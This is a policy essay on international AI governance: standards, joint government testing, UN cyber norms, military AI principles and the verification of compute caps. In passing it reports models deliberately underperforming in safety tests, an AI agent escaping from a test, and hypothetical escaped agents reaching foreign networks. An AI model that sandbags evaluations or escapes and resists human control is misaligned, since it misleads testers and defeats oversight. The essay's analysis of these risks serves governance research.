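To meet ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation must adopt policies and objectives for its AI, assess and treat the risks, check the results and keep improving. ISO (2023) describes the standard as a way to manage AI across an organisation, "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". Two companies that follow the required procedures could therefore hold the same certificate even if one has a model that can break into a hospital's network and the other has a model that can barely write a working program. The certificate helps a customer judge whether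 a supplier is careful, but a foreign government would learn almost nothing from it about what the supplier's model can do.

SC 42's newer projects come closer to what governments need. They include work on reporting AI incidents, which might eventually supply the shared definitions that a US–China channel lacks, and a series of standards on testing AI systems. The work is slow. In 2025 the group responsible for the testing series planned its general introduction on a 36-month horizon, and its standard for systems that keep learning on a horizon of five years or more. Another group also listed a "potential AGI related topic" (artificial general intelligence) at five years or more. The new areas of work listed by ISO/IEC JTC 1 do not include a test of whether a model can help someone attack a network or build a weapon.

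Governments have started to write such tests at home. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking ability of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The following month, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). An oversight body, or an agreement to cap what models can do, would need a measure that all its members accept, which national tests developed separately will not provide.

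### What government institutes have tested together

A network of government institutes that evaluate advanced AI comes closest to providing a common test. Its members founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) in December 2025, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. Neither China nor Russia is among its ten members, which are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

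The network has run three joint testing exercises. *International joint testing exercise*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the third, held in 2025. That exercise dealt with AI agents, and the participants cared more about whether their methods worked than about how the models scored.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes tested two models as agents on about 1,500 tasks, with 1,200 software tools, in nine languages, including Mandarin, although no Chinese institute took part. Two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and human reviewers checked their judgements. In English the agents passed about 40 per cent of the time. The best result in any language was about 57 per cent for one agent and 35 per cent for the other. Some models had reached about 99 per cent in an earlier exercise based on conversation,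 but that exercise used different models and topics, so the results are only roughly comparable.

The judging models disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases, and were too lenient in most languages. They also differed noticeably from each other. So two governments could watch an agent do the same things and report different safety scores because they used different judging models.

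UK AISI led the part on hacking. British, Australian and EU testers ran two freely available models on two public sets of hacking tasks. They began with identical settings, including ten attempts per task, and then changed them one at a time. One model became less accurate as the testers increased the randomness of its output, while the other hardly changed. Doubling the amount of text the agents could process produced almost no extra successes. The testers also found faults in their own software, and the agents ran into these faults on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed.

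Most of the changes in the hacking tests made little difference, which is a mildly encouraging sign that scores can be compared. But the testers used only two models and a few variations, and they warn that more capable models may respond differently. The software faults may matter more, because if an institute had published only a low score, outsiders could not have told whether the agent was weak or the test was broken.

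In July 2026 the network completed its first guide to good practice, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises testers to define what they want to measure before they start, keep records and score all answers in the same way. They may vary the prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may conceal what another can do. The guide covers only tests that software can grade, and leaves out attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task. A rival would probably learn more from those than from the tests the guide covers. The members intend to work on agents next.

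American participation is uneven. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, does not name the United States among the participants in the second exercise, and UK AISI does not name it among those in the third. Japan AISI counts ten countries, one more than UK AISI lists, so there may have been some American involvement.

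The US government also has political aims for the network. CAISI, the American member, takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). China could hardly join on those terms, but it could still use the methods the network publishes.

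### Where the two countries' scientists meet

Chinese and American scientists work together more easily than their governments do. China has been American researchers' largest foreign partner on AI safety papers since 2017, according to Bucknall and colleagues, although most American work in the field has no foreign co-author.

In April 2025 more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore and drew up a shared research agenda, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). A second meeting in May 2026 led to a new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Government institutes also contributed, including those of Britain, Japan and South Korea, as did a think tank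 under China's industry ministry. The list of contributors includes no US government body.

They agreed on the need for harder tests of hacking ability, shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI, and clear red lines for abilities that would let a model escape human control. These are research priorities, and Casper and colleagues stress that their paper is not a policy document. Nobody at Alibaba or OpenAI promised to stop at a red line, and researchers still have to work out where to draw the lines.

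The International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses, has had more formal support from governments. Britain led the work on the interim edition of May 2024, and 30 countries contributed, including the United States and China. According to *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), the February 2026 edition cites evidence that some models have begun to underperform deliberately in safety tests. This complicates the case for common testing, because if a model can hide an ability, two rivals could follow the same method, get the same low score and both be wrong about what the model can do.

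The United Nations General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in 2025. An advisory body had recommended an independent panel that would publish an annual survey of AI's abilities, opportunities and risks. Such a review can settle some facts before diplomats start to bargain, though Bucknall and colleagues warn that governments may use it to serve their national interests.

Alongside the panel, the UN launched a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in September 2025, an annual meeting whose subjects include making national rules compatible. The United States had opposed it in the Security Council the day before, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to take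 central control of AI. The first meeting went ahead in Geneva in July 2026.

### China's world organisation

China supports a leading role for the UN, but it has also set up its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, days after the Trump administration published its AI action plan (The Next Web, 2026). A year later 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the agreement founding it in Shanghai. WAICO is outside the UN system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), although the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing.

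The best argument for WAICO is that the groups that write tests have left out most of the world. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that Guterres told the founding conference that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI. Xi Jinping also pledged 5,000 training places over five years. WAICO's founding aims, to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, are too broad to show whether it will produce a test or a technical standard.

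The United States has not joined WAICO. Kratsios's objection at the UN to international control of AI would also apply to it. American critics also object to the model of government behind Chinese proposals. *Reading between the lines*, from the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, argues that China uses the word "sovereignty" to mean state control and works through international forums to spread that model. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) complains that China put "World" in the name and left out the United States. It presents a September 2026 statement by G20 ministers as the start of an American answer, but China's representatives joined that statement too.

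| Forum | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| SC 42 (standards) | Holds the chair and secretariat | Leads one working group |
| NAAIMES (testing methods) | Member | Not a member |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Companies and researchers, but no government body | Companies, researchers and a state think tank |
| International AI Safety Report, 2024 interim edition | Took part | Took part |
| UN Global Dialogue | Opposed its launch | Supports a leading role for the UN |
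| WAICO | Not a member | Founder and host |

Both countries take part in the forums that produce management standards, research agendas and reviews of evidence, but they do not yet test models together in any of them.

### What rivals could safely work on together

Governments have reasons to be careful about joint testing. Bucknall and colleagues identify four things that can go wrong when a state works on AI safety with a rival:

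- The work may make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It may help the rival more than it helps the state itself.
- It may reveal other secrets, such as weak points in the state's infrastructure.
- It may give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

They then apply these criteria to four kinds of joint work.

| Joint work | Main dangers | What limits them |
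|---|---|---|
| Methods of verification | Inspectors may see a data centre's security; a rival may build in a way to cheat | The check can be confined to a claim both sides already know |
| Shared protocols and good practice | States may write them to suit themselves | They record existing knowledge and require no access to models |
| Shared infrastructure | A rival may misuse shared computers or tamper with them | General software for running tests reveals little |
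| Evaluations | Test methods may improve a rival's models; testers may need access to secret systems | Tests of less sensitive behaviour, such as bias, reveal little |

Verification and protocols appear to be less difficult areas for cooperation. Verification need only confirm a claim, not uncover anything new. An inspector who checks whether a company trained a model on a particular dataset learns only yes or no, but may learn a great deal by trying to find out what data the company used. The Open Skies Treaty applied the same idea to observation flights, letting members fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors whose resolution they had agreed in advance.

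One side could still design a flaw into the method so that it can later pretend to comply. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find faults.

Protocols are well suited to cooperation between rivals because two states can write down practices they both already follow without revealing much technical knowledge to each other. They could agree, for example, on what counts as an AI incident or on the steps a company should take when a model crosses a danger threshold.

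The United States shared more than this with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, when it handed over basic designs for the devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Both sides wanted to avoid an accidental detonation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. Few tests of dangerous AI abilities would be so easy to share without revealing something about the ability itself.

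Bucknall and colleagues compare the risks of these areas and leave the specific benefits to later research. Their ranking therefore helps show where rivals can start, but it is of little use for judging what would reassure them most. A protocol that records what both sides know is safe partly because it discloses little. A government worried about a rival's hacking models would learn far more from a joint evaluation, which is one of the riskier options.

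### Sharing a test without teaching the danger

Evaluations are risky because a good test of a dangerous ability has to find the most that a model can do, and the techniques for doing this, known as elicitation, can also improve the model. For example, telling a language model to "think step by step" markedly raised its performance on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their products. A shared test would also let a weapons programme measure its progress.

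Governments can reduce this risk by sharing their testing methods but keeping the questions secret. Canada's institute similarly recommends that testers be open about their purpose and method but withhold sensitive details, such as datasets on biological weapons or hacking, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Secrecy also keeps a test accurate, since a model that has seen the questions in training will score too well.

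When test questions are secret, neither side can tell whether the other's test is as hard as its own. Both could run their tests on the same freely available model and exchange the results. If that model scored 30 per cent on the American test and 50 per cent on the Chinese one, each government would know that the Chinese test was easier, at least for a model of that strength. Neither would have to reveal a question or give the other access to a secret model. The exchange on testing methods that Washington and Beijing are planning could begin this way. This method would make honest scores comparable, but it would not stop either side from lying about its best models.

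### The same words for different aims

Even careful wording can conceal a disagreement. Xi told the Shanghai conference that China would keep AI safe, reliable and controllable, and an American official could agree to the same words. But while an engineer takes "controllable" to mean that an operator can stop the system, a censor may also take it to mean that the system avoids certain subjects. The two countries may also want AI for different purposes. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) contrasts the American story of a race to superintelligence with the very different account that a Chinese expert gave at a meeting in Tokyo.

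This objection is stronger against declarations of principle than against tests. NAAIMES asks testers to define precisely what they are measuring and to state what they have left out. Defining "controllable" this way would produce at least two tests. In one, an operator orders an agent to stop halfway through a task, and the tester records whether it stops and whether it later restarts on its own. In the other, the tester counts how often a model refuses to answer political questions. The United States and China could adopt only the first as a common standard, without agreeing on what a well-controlled AI system should be allowed to say.

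## The case for rules of conduct, voluntary or binding

A shared test can show whether an AI agent stops when its operator tells it to, but it does not oblige a government to keep an agent that fails away from another country's power grid. Supporters of rules of conduct want states to say in advance which acts are off limits. Other governments can then predict what a state that follows the rules will do, and they have an agreed reason to respond when a state breaks them.

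The major powers have had voluntary rules of conduct for cyber operations since 2015, and have argued since then about whether to make them legally binding. The rules for military AI are newer, and fewer major powers accept them.

### The eleven norms

The UN General Assembly first took up cyber security in 1998. From 2004 the UN convened six groups of government experts and two working groups open to all states. *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026) reports that four of the expert groups and both working groups reached agreement. In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven voluntary norms, and the General Assembly called on every state to be guided by them. Diplomats refer to each norm by its letter in the experts' report.

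| Norm | What a state agrees to do |
|---|---|
| A | Work with other states to make digital technology more secure and prevent harmful practices |
| B | After an incident, consider all the relevant information, including the wider context, the difficulty of attribution and the consequences |
| C | Not knowingly let anyone use its territory for cyber operations that break international law |
| D | Share information and help to prosecute terrorists and criminals who use digital technology |
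| E | Respect human rights online, including privacy and freedom of expression |
| F | Not conduct or knowingly support cyber operations that break international law and intentionally damage critical infrastructure or impair its services to the public |
| G | Protect its own critical infrastructure |
| H | Respond to appropriate requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack, and to requests to curb attacks coming from its own territory |
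| I | Take reasonable steps to keep supply chains secure, and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and hidden functions |
| J | Encourage people to report software vulnerabilities responsibly, and share remedies |
| K | Not harm another state's emergency response teams for cyber incidents, or use its own teams to attack others |

Only norms C, F and K are plain prohibitions. Most of the others ask a state to cooperate or to improve its domestic practices, so a government can follow them without giving up any offensive capability. In 2021 a later group of experts added guidance on carrying out the norms, according to interface's *The new United Nations mechanism on cybersecurity*. The *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* reaffirmed all eleven and repeated that states could develop more over time.

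Small states tend to discuss the norms in concrete terms. In July 2026 Tonga told a UN meeting that ransomware had encrypted its national health information system the year before, and thanked the partners who helped. Under norm H, states should give such help. Vanuatu, which coordinates disaster relief across 83 islands, asked other states to affirm that the norms protect its early-warning network. Both statements appear in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an unofficial transcript made by speech recognition.

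### How a promise without legal force could work

In *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (2016), Martha Finnemore and Duncan Hollis argue that a norm needs a group it applies to, a behaviour it calls for or forbids, a reason why the group regards that behaviour as proper, and an expectation that members actually share. In norm K, the group is the UN's members, the behaviour is leaving emergency response teams alone, and the reason is a political commitment endorsed by the General Assembly. The shared expectation is the hardest part to establish, because a text cannot create it by itself. Finnemore and Hollis therefore pay as much attention to the process that follows an agreement as to its text. In that process, states win each other over through incentives, persuasion and the wish to belong to a group.

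An agreed norm gives states a common reference point. Before 2015, a government whose power grid had been hacked might first have had to argue that hacking power grids was wrong. It can now cite norm F. Switzerland said at a meeting in July that the norms allow other countries to "assess the activities of States". Even Ukraine and Russia, which are at war, used the norms this way at the same meeting, and neither disputed the norms themselves. Ukraine said that Russia had broken those on critical infrastructure and on the use of its territory, and Russia replied that there was "no more brazen violator" of the framework than Ukraine.

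A norm could also restrain a state that cares about its reputation. A government that wants to sell telecommunications equipment, win votes at the UN or persuade other countries to sign its treaties has something to lose if they come to see it as unreliable. A norm therefore has less force against a state that the countries accusing it already distrust.

A norm can also help states respond together. On 13 July 2026 Romania, other EU members and allies condemned cyber activities by groups that they said Russia controlled. The EU told the July meeting how its members reach such decisions. The EU carries out norm B by pooling what national cyber agencies, EU bodies and the police agency Europol know. The 27 governments can then choose from a set of diplomatic measures, including public attribution, and the response should be proportionate to the operation's effects.

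International law limits how a state can respond to a cyber operation against it. If the operation broke only a voluntary norm, the victim may respond with retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts such as expelling diplomats. If it also broke international law, the victim may take countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts that the law permits within certain limits. A treaty would allow countermeasures against a breach of any rule it contained.

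Jervis's game shows how large the penalty might have to be. Let $r$ be the chance that other states identify a breach and respond, and $L$ the loss that their response inflicts. If the breaching state faces this risk whatever its rival does, holding back pays when

$$p\,(CC - DC) + rL > (1 - p)\,(DD - CD)$$

When states' aims really conflict and trust alone is not enough, the expected penalty for a breach, $rL$, can still produce restraint. Suppose a state would gain 2 units by exploiting a restrained rival, would lose 4 by being the only one to hold back, and thinks its rival is equally likely to hold back or not. The expected penalty must exceed 3 units to make restraint the better choice. If there is only a one in four chance that others will identify the breach and respond, the response must inflict a loss of more than 12 units, three times the loss from holding back alone. A joint statement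 of condemnation is unlikely to do that much damage.

A norm might also help by making each side more confident that the other will follow it. If the state became 90 per cent sure of its rival's restraint, the expected penalty would have to exceed only 2.2. A norm has this effect only if rivals expect each other to obey it, and the example does not show whether states do obey.

### A new treaty or existing law

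Russia wants to make the norms binding. According to the United Nations transcript for 22 July, it told the July meeting that voluntary rules were "clearly insufficient" and that only legal force could guarantee compliance and settle differences of interpretation. It cited the UN Convention against Cybercrime, a treaty it had proposed. The convention opened for signature in October 2025, and 78 countries had signed by July. Russia's next goal is a convention on international information security, which would deal with conflicts between states. NAIIS, a Russian association that takes part in the UN talks, calls progress towards binding obligations the UN forum's most important function.

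China's position overlaps with Russia's but is not identical. It told the meeting that states should discuss and conclude a new legal instrument, and that Russia's proposed convention could serve as "a very good basis for discussion", which is less than a commitment to the text. It also wants to add new norms on four subjects:

- the effect of AI on cyber security, including some kind of barrier around frontier models
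- data security
- critical infrastructure
- supply chains, which it says other countries are breaking up for political reasons

China's proposal on infrastructure would go further than norm F, which does not mention theft. The transcript is garbled at this point, but China seems to have said that states should neither damage other countries' critical infrastructure nor steal key data from it. Banning such theft would rule out some ordinary espionage, which major powers have generally been unwilling to give up.

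The United States opposes a treaty. In March 2026 it said it would not support any change to the forum's mandate that "implies that there are gaps in existing international law" or would create new binding obligations, according to the United Nations' *First Organizational Session of the new Global Mechanism*. Digital Watch, which follows the talks, reported that the United States had already joined France, Estonia and New Zealand in July 2025 in asking to delete passages that encouraged new norms.

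The United States has changed its position on the law less than its attitude to the UN. It was one of the main architects of the UN's cyber framework, but the Trump administration judges such forums by their short-term returns, according to Pawlak and Painter in *Resetting cyber relations with the United States*. In its March statement, the United States called the new forum a milestone but complained that its founding report mentioned gender and the UN's development goals.

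European governments also prefer to apply existing law. The European Union (2026) committed to the "full and effective implementation" of the UN framework. Ireland called demands for new binding rules premature, and France called the debate about them secondary. More than 100 states have now published their views, alone or through a regional body, on how international law applies to cyber operations. Britain argues that clearer limits on lawful behaviour lower the risk of miscalculation.

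### What each side fears in the other's text

All UN members accept that international law, including the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, applies to cyber operations. One Western fear is that if they also agreed that a new treaty was needed to fill gaps, a state accused of an attack before the treaty took effect could claim that existing law did not cover its operation. The United States therefore objects even to wording that implies a gap.

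Another fear is that rules could be used to control content. Western officials usually use "cyber security" to mean protecting computers, networks and data. Russia and China often prefer the term "information security", which can include protecting a society from what people say. In 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan submitted a draft code of conduct to the UN. It asked states to cooperate in curbing information that undermined other countries' stability or their "spiritual and cultural environment". A revised version in 2015 dropped that phrase, but still asked states to curb information that incited terrorism, separatism or extremism. A draft convention that Russia circulated in 2011 treated mass psychological campaigns against a population as part of information war.

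A government could use such wording to call a foreign newspaper's reporting a hostile act and to demand that the newspaper's home country stop it. Portugal responded to this idea in July by insisting that states have a binding duty to protect free expression across borders, including anonymous expression. But Portugal also accepted that states have a role in countering foreign disinformation campaigns, and Ukraine accused Russia of spreading disinformation during the meeting. Governments on both sides think some messages threaten their security, but they disagree about whether a treaty should allow a state to suppress them.

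Western governments also doubt that Russia would keep a treaty. Ukraine pointed out that Russia has broken the UN Charter even though it is legally binding. This is a fair reply to the claim that legal force guarantees compliance, but the same objection would apply to almost any treaty with Russia.

Supporters of a treaty also have concerns about applying existing law. Cuba argued that applying it automatically would treat a cyber attack like a military one and allow the victim to invoke the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. The state claiming self-defence might have blamed the wrong country, since no impartial body determines who was responsible. China wants caution in applying international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, because cyber conflict makes it hard to tell civilians from combatants. It says the involvement of large technology companies makes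 this even harder.

Ireland, Brazil and the EU replied that humanitarian law limits suffering in war and does not legitimise war. That is a good answer to the claim that applying it would militarise cyberspace, but it does not fully answer Cuba's concern about a military response to a mistaken attribution. That concern is reasonable, because the right of self-defence belongs to a different body of law, which governs when a state may use force, and Ukraine told the same meeting that Article 51 applies whatever means an attacker uses.

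Russia wants a rule that a state must provide evidence when it blames another for a cyber attack. The experts' report of 2015 said that accusations should be substantiated, but did not include this among its eleven norms. A General Assembly resolution that Russia sponsored in 2018 included the point in its own list of rules. A strict rule would protect states from false accusations. But evidence can expose how a government traced an attack, so the rule would also protect guilty states when their victims could not prove the accusation without revealing their methods.

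The two camps also disagree about a voluntary checklist of practical steps for carrying out the norms. Many delegations find it useful. Russia says it will discuss the list only if it remains voluntary and does not become "a form of reporting by some states to others". Russia has some reason to worry about this, because Portugal openly hopes to move towards a formal system of mutual accountability and periodic reports on compliance.

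Russia's position is awkward because it argues that voluntary rules fail when nothing ensures that states keep them, but resists an early step towards checking whether they do. Russia replies that states can be expected to implement rules only once the rules are binding. Cuba's proposal is more coherent, since it would combine binding obligations with permanent monitoring.

Many smaller states do not fit into either camp. Kiribati sent three people to New York, who between them handle its cyber security, incident response and legal work. It had spent three years helping to negotiate the cybercrime convention, but afterwards its networks were "not one day better defended". It does not reject new binding rules, but wants help applying the existing ones first. Brazil sees no contradiction between existing law, voluntary norms and a possible future treaty that adds detail. Brazil seems right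 as a matter of law. The dispute continues because each camp expects the other to gain from the order in which existing rules are applied and new ones are negotiated.

### A permanent forum where every state has a veto

These arguments now take place in the Global Mechanism, which *Global Cyber Security* (Meyer, 2026) describes as the UN's first permanent forum on international cyber security. States agreed to create it on 11 July 2025, when the second working group adopted its final report by consensus. It works in five-year cycles, each with a review conference. Its first chair is Egriselda López of El Salvador.

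The first plenary session met in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. It covered threats, norms, international law, confidence-building measures and help for states that lack cyber expertise. Two thematic groups are due to meet there from 7 to 11 December. The first can draw on all five subjects to examine a particular problem, and the second is about building states' capacity. Many delegations want to start with ransomware and attacks on critical infrastructure, because almost every country has these problems.

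The Global Mechanism takes every decision by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. It failed to adopt an agenda in March and adopted one only on the first day of the July plenary, according to the United Nations transcript of the opening. China objected to a procedure that would let the chair choose subjects for the first thematic group on the grounds that they had more support. It said this would "turn consensus into a certain kind of voting", according to the United Nations transcript for that afternoon. China also objected to appointing the groups' leaders without consensus, while Germany regarded those appointments as the chair's prerogative.

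Outside experts can take part only if no state objects. Eight states raised objections before the July meeting, and López's consultations did not change their minds. Britain complained that those excluded included scholars from the University of Exeter who had written a practical handbook on international law and cyber operations. The exclusions matter because companies own much of the infrastructure that the norms are supposed to protect, and government lawyers may not know how it works.

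Despite these delays, consensus had the advantage of producing a result that all three major powers support. A majority could have passed a stronger text without Russia or China, but neither would have felt bound by it. The working group reached agreement while Russia was at war with Ukraine. Kiribati was concerned that the forum might now spend the time between meetings on procedure.

### Principles for military AI

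Governments have dealt with the military uses of AI mostly outside the Global Mechanism. Their main texts, all voluntary, come from an American initiative and from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) that the Netherlands and South Korea started.

The United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague in February 2023, and published a revised text that November. States that endorse the declaration say they will apply its measures to their own armed forces. Under these measures, senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses such as weapons, military lawyers should review new systems, and operators should have training. Each system should have a well-defined purpose, and its developers should test it rigorously for that purpose throughout its life. Militaries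 should also be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. By late 2024 nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan.

The REAIM texts are broader and say less about engineering. The 2023 call to action invited states to develop national strategies and principles. The 2024 "blueprint" from Seoul said that humans remain responsible for the use of military AI and should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed 20 principles, Reuters reported. These included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, testing, and sharing information about national oversight where security allowed.

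| Text | Main request | United States endorsed | China endorsed | Russia endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Oversee, test and be able to switch off one's own systems | Yes | No | No |
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, 2023 | Develop national strategies and principles | Yes | Yes | No |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, 2024 | Keep humans responsible, including for nuclear decisions | Yes | No | No |
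| REAIM principles, A Coruña, 2026 | Apply 20 principles on responsibility, command and testing | No | No | No |

The organisers did not invite Russia to the first two summits. The REAIM texts became more specific over time, and first China and then the United States stopped endorsing them, but the added detail does not fully explain their decisions. Two months after China declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint, Xi Jinping agreed with President Joe Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the blueprint's sentence on this point alone is unlikely to have put China off. In 2026 some delegates told Reuters that strained relations between the United States and its European allies had made countries reluctant to sign. A state's decision to endorse a text may therefore depend as much on its relations with the hosts as on its view of the principles.

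The Political Declaration asks each state to test and supervise its own systems, which might prevent some of the accidents that rivals fear, but it does not ask states to show anyone the results. A Chinese officer unsure whether an American drone was under control would learn from it only that the United States had said it would test its drones. The endorsing states are also mostly American allies and partners. They may benefit from common practices, but the misunderstandings most likely to lead to war are with countries that did not endorse the declaration.

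### Does wording that everyone accepts forbid anything?

Critics of such rules suspect that rivals can agree only on words that leave them free to do as they like. Norm F is the best test of this suspicion because it deals with the attacks that states fear most. It covers operations that break international law, so a state that considers its operation lawful can say that the norm does not apply. It also covers only operations that cause damage or loss of service. US officials say that Volt Typhoon gained access to American infrastructure so that China could attack in a crisis. The norm does not clearly forbid such access until someone uses it, and the same is true of any similar access that the United States may have in China.

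The norms also fail to cover accidents. Norm F refers to intentional damage, so a state that orders an AI agent to shut down a foreign power station breaks it just as it would by using human hackers. Brazil made a related point when it said that the norms had lasted because they deal with actions and not particular technologies. But neither norm F nor norm C, which concerns a state that *knowingly* allows others to misuse its territory, covers an agent that escapes from a company's test and causes damage nobody wanted. This gap makes China's case for a norm on frontier AI stronger than Western demands to implement the existing eleven norms first would suggest, although China has not said what its "barrier" would consist of.

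The negotiating record also supports the critics, since the texts lost provisions that would have made them more demanding. Digital Watch reported that negotiators removed the checklist from the final report in July 2025, to the disappointment of many delegations. The report also left out explicit language on humanitarian law, which Switzerland regretted on behalf of a large group of states. The first version of the Political Declaration, in February 2023, said that states should keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, but the November version left this out.

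The objection goes too far if it means that the norms forbid nothing. Norm K's protection of emergency response teams is fairly easy to understand, perhaps because few states gain much by attacking them. A state that shut down a hospital system in peacetime would clearly violate norm F. Russia's resistance to reporting is also hard to explain if the norms require so little that any government could show it was following them.

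Vague wording can also become more precise. Finnemore and Hollis argue that states can agree on what to do without agreeing on why, and that this lets them work out the meaning through practice. The 2021 guidance was one such step, and Vanuatu's request about disaster warnings could be another. The process is slow, and the major powers have many chances to stop it. It is most likely to succeed with conduct they value little, and least likely with espionage and the preparation of attacks, which are at the centre of the security dilemma.

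Britain's latest proposal will face the same difficulty. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a statement in which Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain intends to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and the use of AI for good. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, which no REAIM summit brought together, so the proposal could at least reach all three, but the G20 also works by consensus.

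The promise to keep humans in control is probably the easiest part of the compact to agree on, but it would forbid very little by itself. A government could claim to honour it by having an official approve an AI system's decisions faster than anyone could read them. The parts on disclosure and independent checks could restrict governments more if they were precise. Suppose the compact required a state to tell others within a day that an AI agent had escaped from a test and reached their networks. A government that stayed silent for a week would clearly have broken that rule, but it could still claim to have met a requirement for "appropriate" disclosure.

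## The case for limits that can be verified

Even under a precise rule, such as one that gives states one day to report an escaped AI agent, a government that hides an escape faces no consequences unless somebody finds out. Supporters of verified limits think disclosures and promises about dangerous AI will matter only when other states can check them. They want rivals to cap some part of AI development, such as the size of training runs, and to let each other verify compliance.

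The case for verifiable limits starts from the fear of falling behind. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) points out that a state that is careful with its own AI can still be harmed by a careless rival's systems, and will also have weakened its own industry. OpenAI's leaders describe the same problem among companies. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they say that in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a test, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". They want shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind.

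In Jervis's game, the harm of holding back alone is $DD - CD$. A state suffers all of that harm only if its rival cheats and nobody notices in time. Let $d$ be the chance that checks expose cheating early enough for the state to restart its own programme without lasting loss. Holding back then pays when

$$p\,(CC - DC) > (1 - p)(1 - d)\,(DD - CD)$$

Without checks, a state with nine times as much to lose if its rival cheats as to gain if its rival complies would need to be more than 90 per cent sure of compliance before accepting a limit. If checks would catch nine cheats out of ten, it would need to be only about 47 per cent sure. The rival also has less to gain from cheating, because it knows it will probably be caught.

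Detecting a violation early enough is difficult. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, bases its inspection timetable on how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into a bomb. An AI agreement would need a similar timetable, since a yearly inspection could miss an entire 90-day training run.

### Six ways to check

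Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train any model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Inspectors would have to establish where the chips are, what they are doing, and that there are no others. Baker and colleagues warn that a system of checks is only as strong as its weakest part. Even perfect records from every declared data centre would be little proof of compliance if a country could hide another one.

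*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts the available methods by how much help they need from the state under inspection. Satellites need none, inspectors need permission to enter, and hardware safeguards need agreement on the chips.

| Method | What it can show | What else the inspector learns | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring chips and data centres | How much computing power a state admits to having | Where to aim a strike or an intrusion | Possible now, but rivals do not exchange such lists |
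| Inspection | Whether the declared chips are where the state says | The site's layout, security and suppliers | The techniques exist; the permission does not |
| Monitoring power and networks | Whether a site is busy and whether its chips are working together | When the site is busiest, which may hint at new projects | Satellites and meters do; network monitors for this purpose need development |
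| Records of computation | What the declared chips did | Parts of the model and its training data, unless a sealed computer does the checking | Only in experiments on small models |
| Hardware safeguards | Where a chip is, what it is running or how much it has done | Whatever the chip reports, possibly more than its owner knows | Some features do, but none that two rival states both trust |
| Interviews and whistleblowing | Hidden sites and secret projects | Anything the person knows, including unrelated secrets | Within some countries, but not between rivals |

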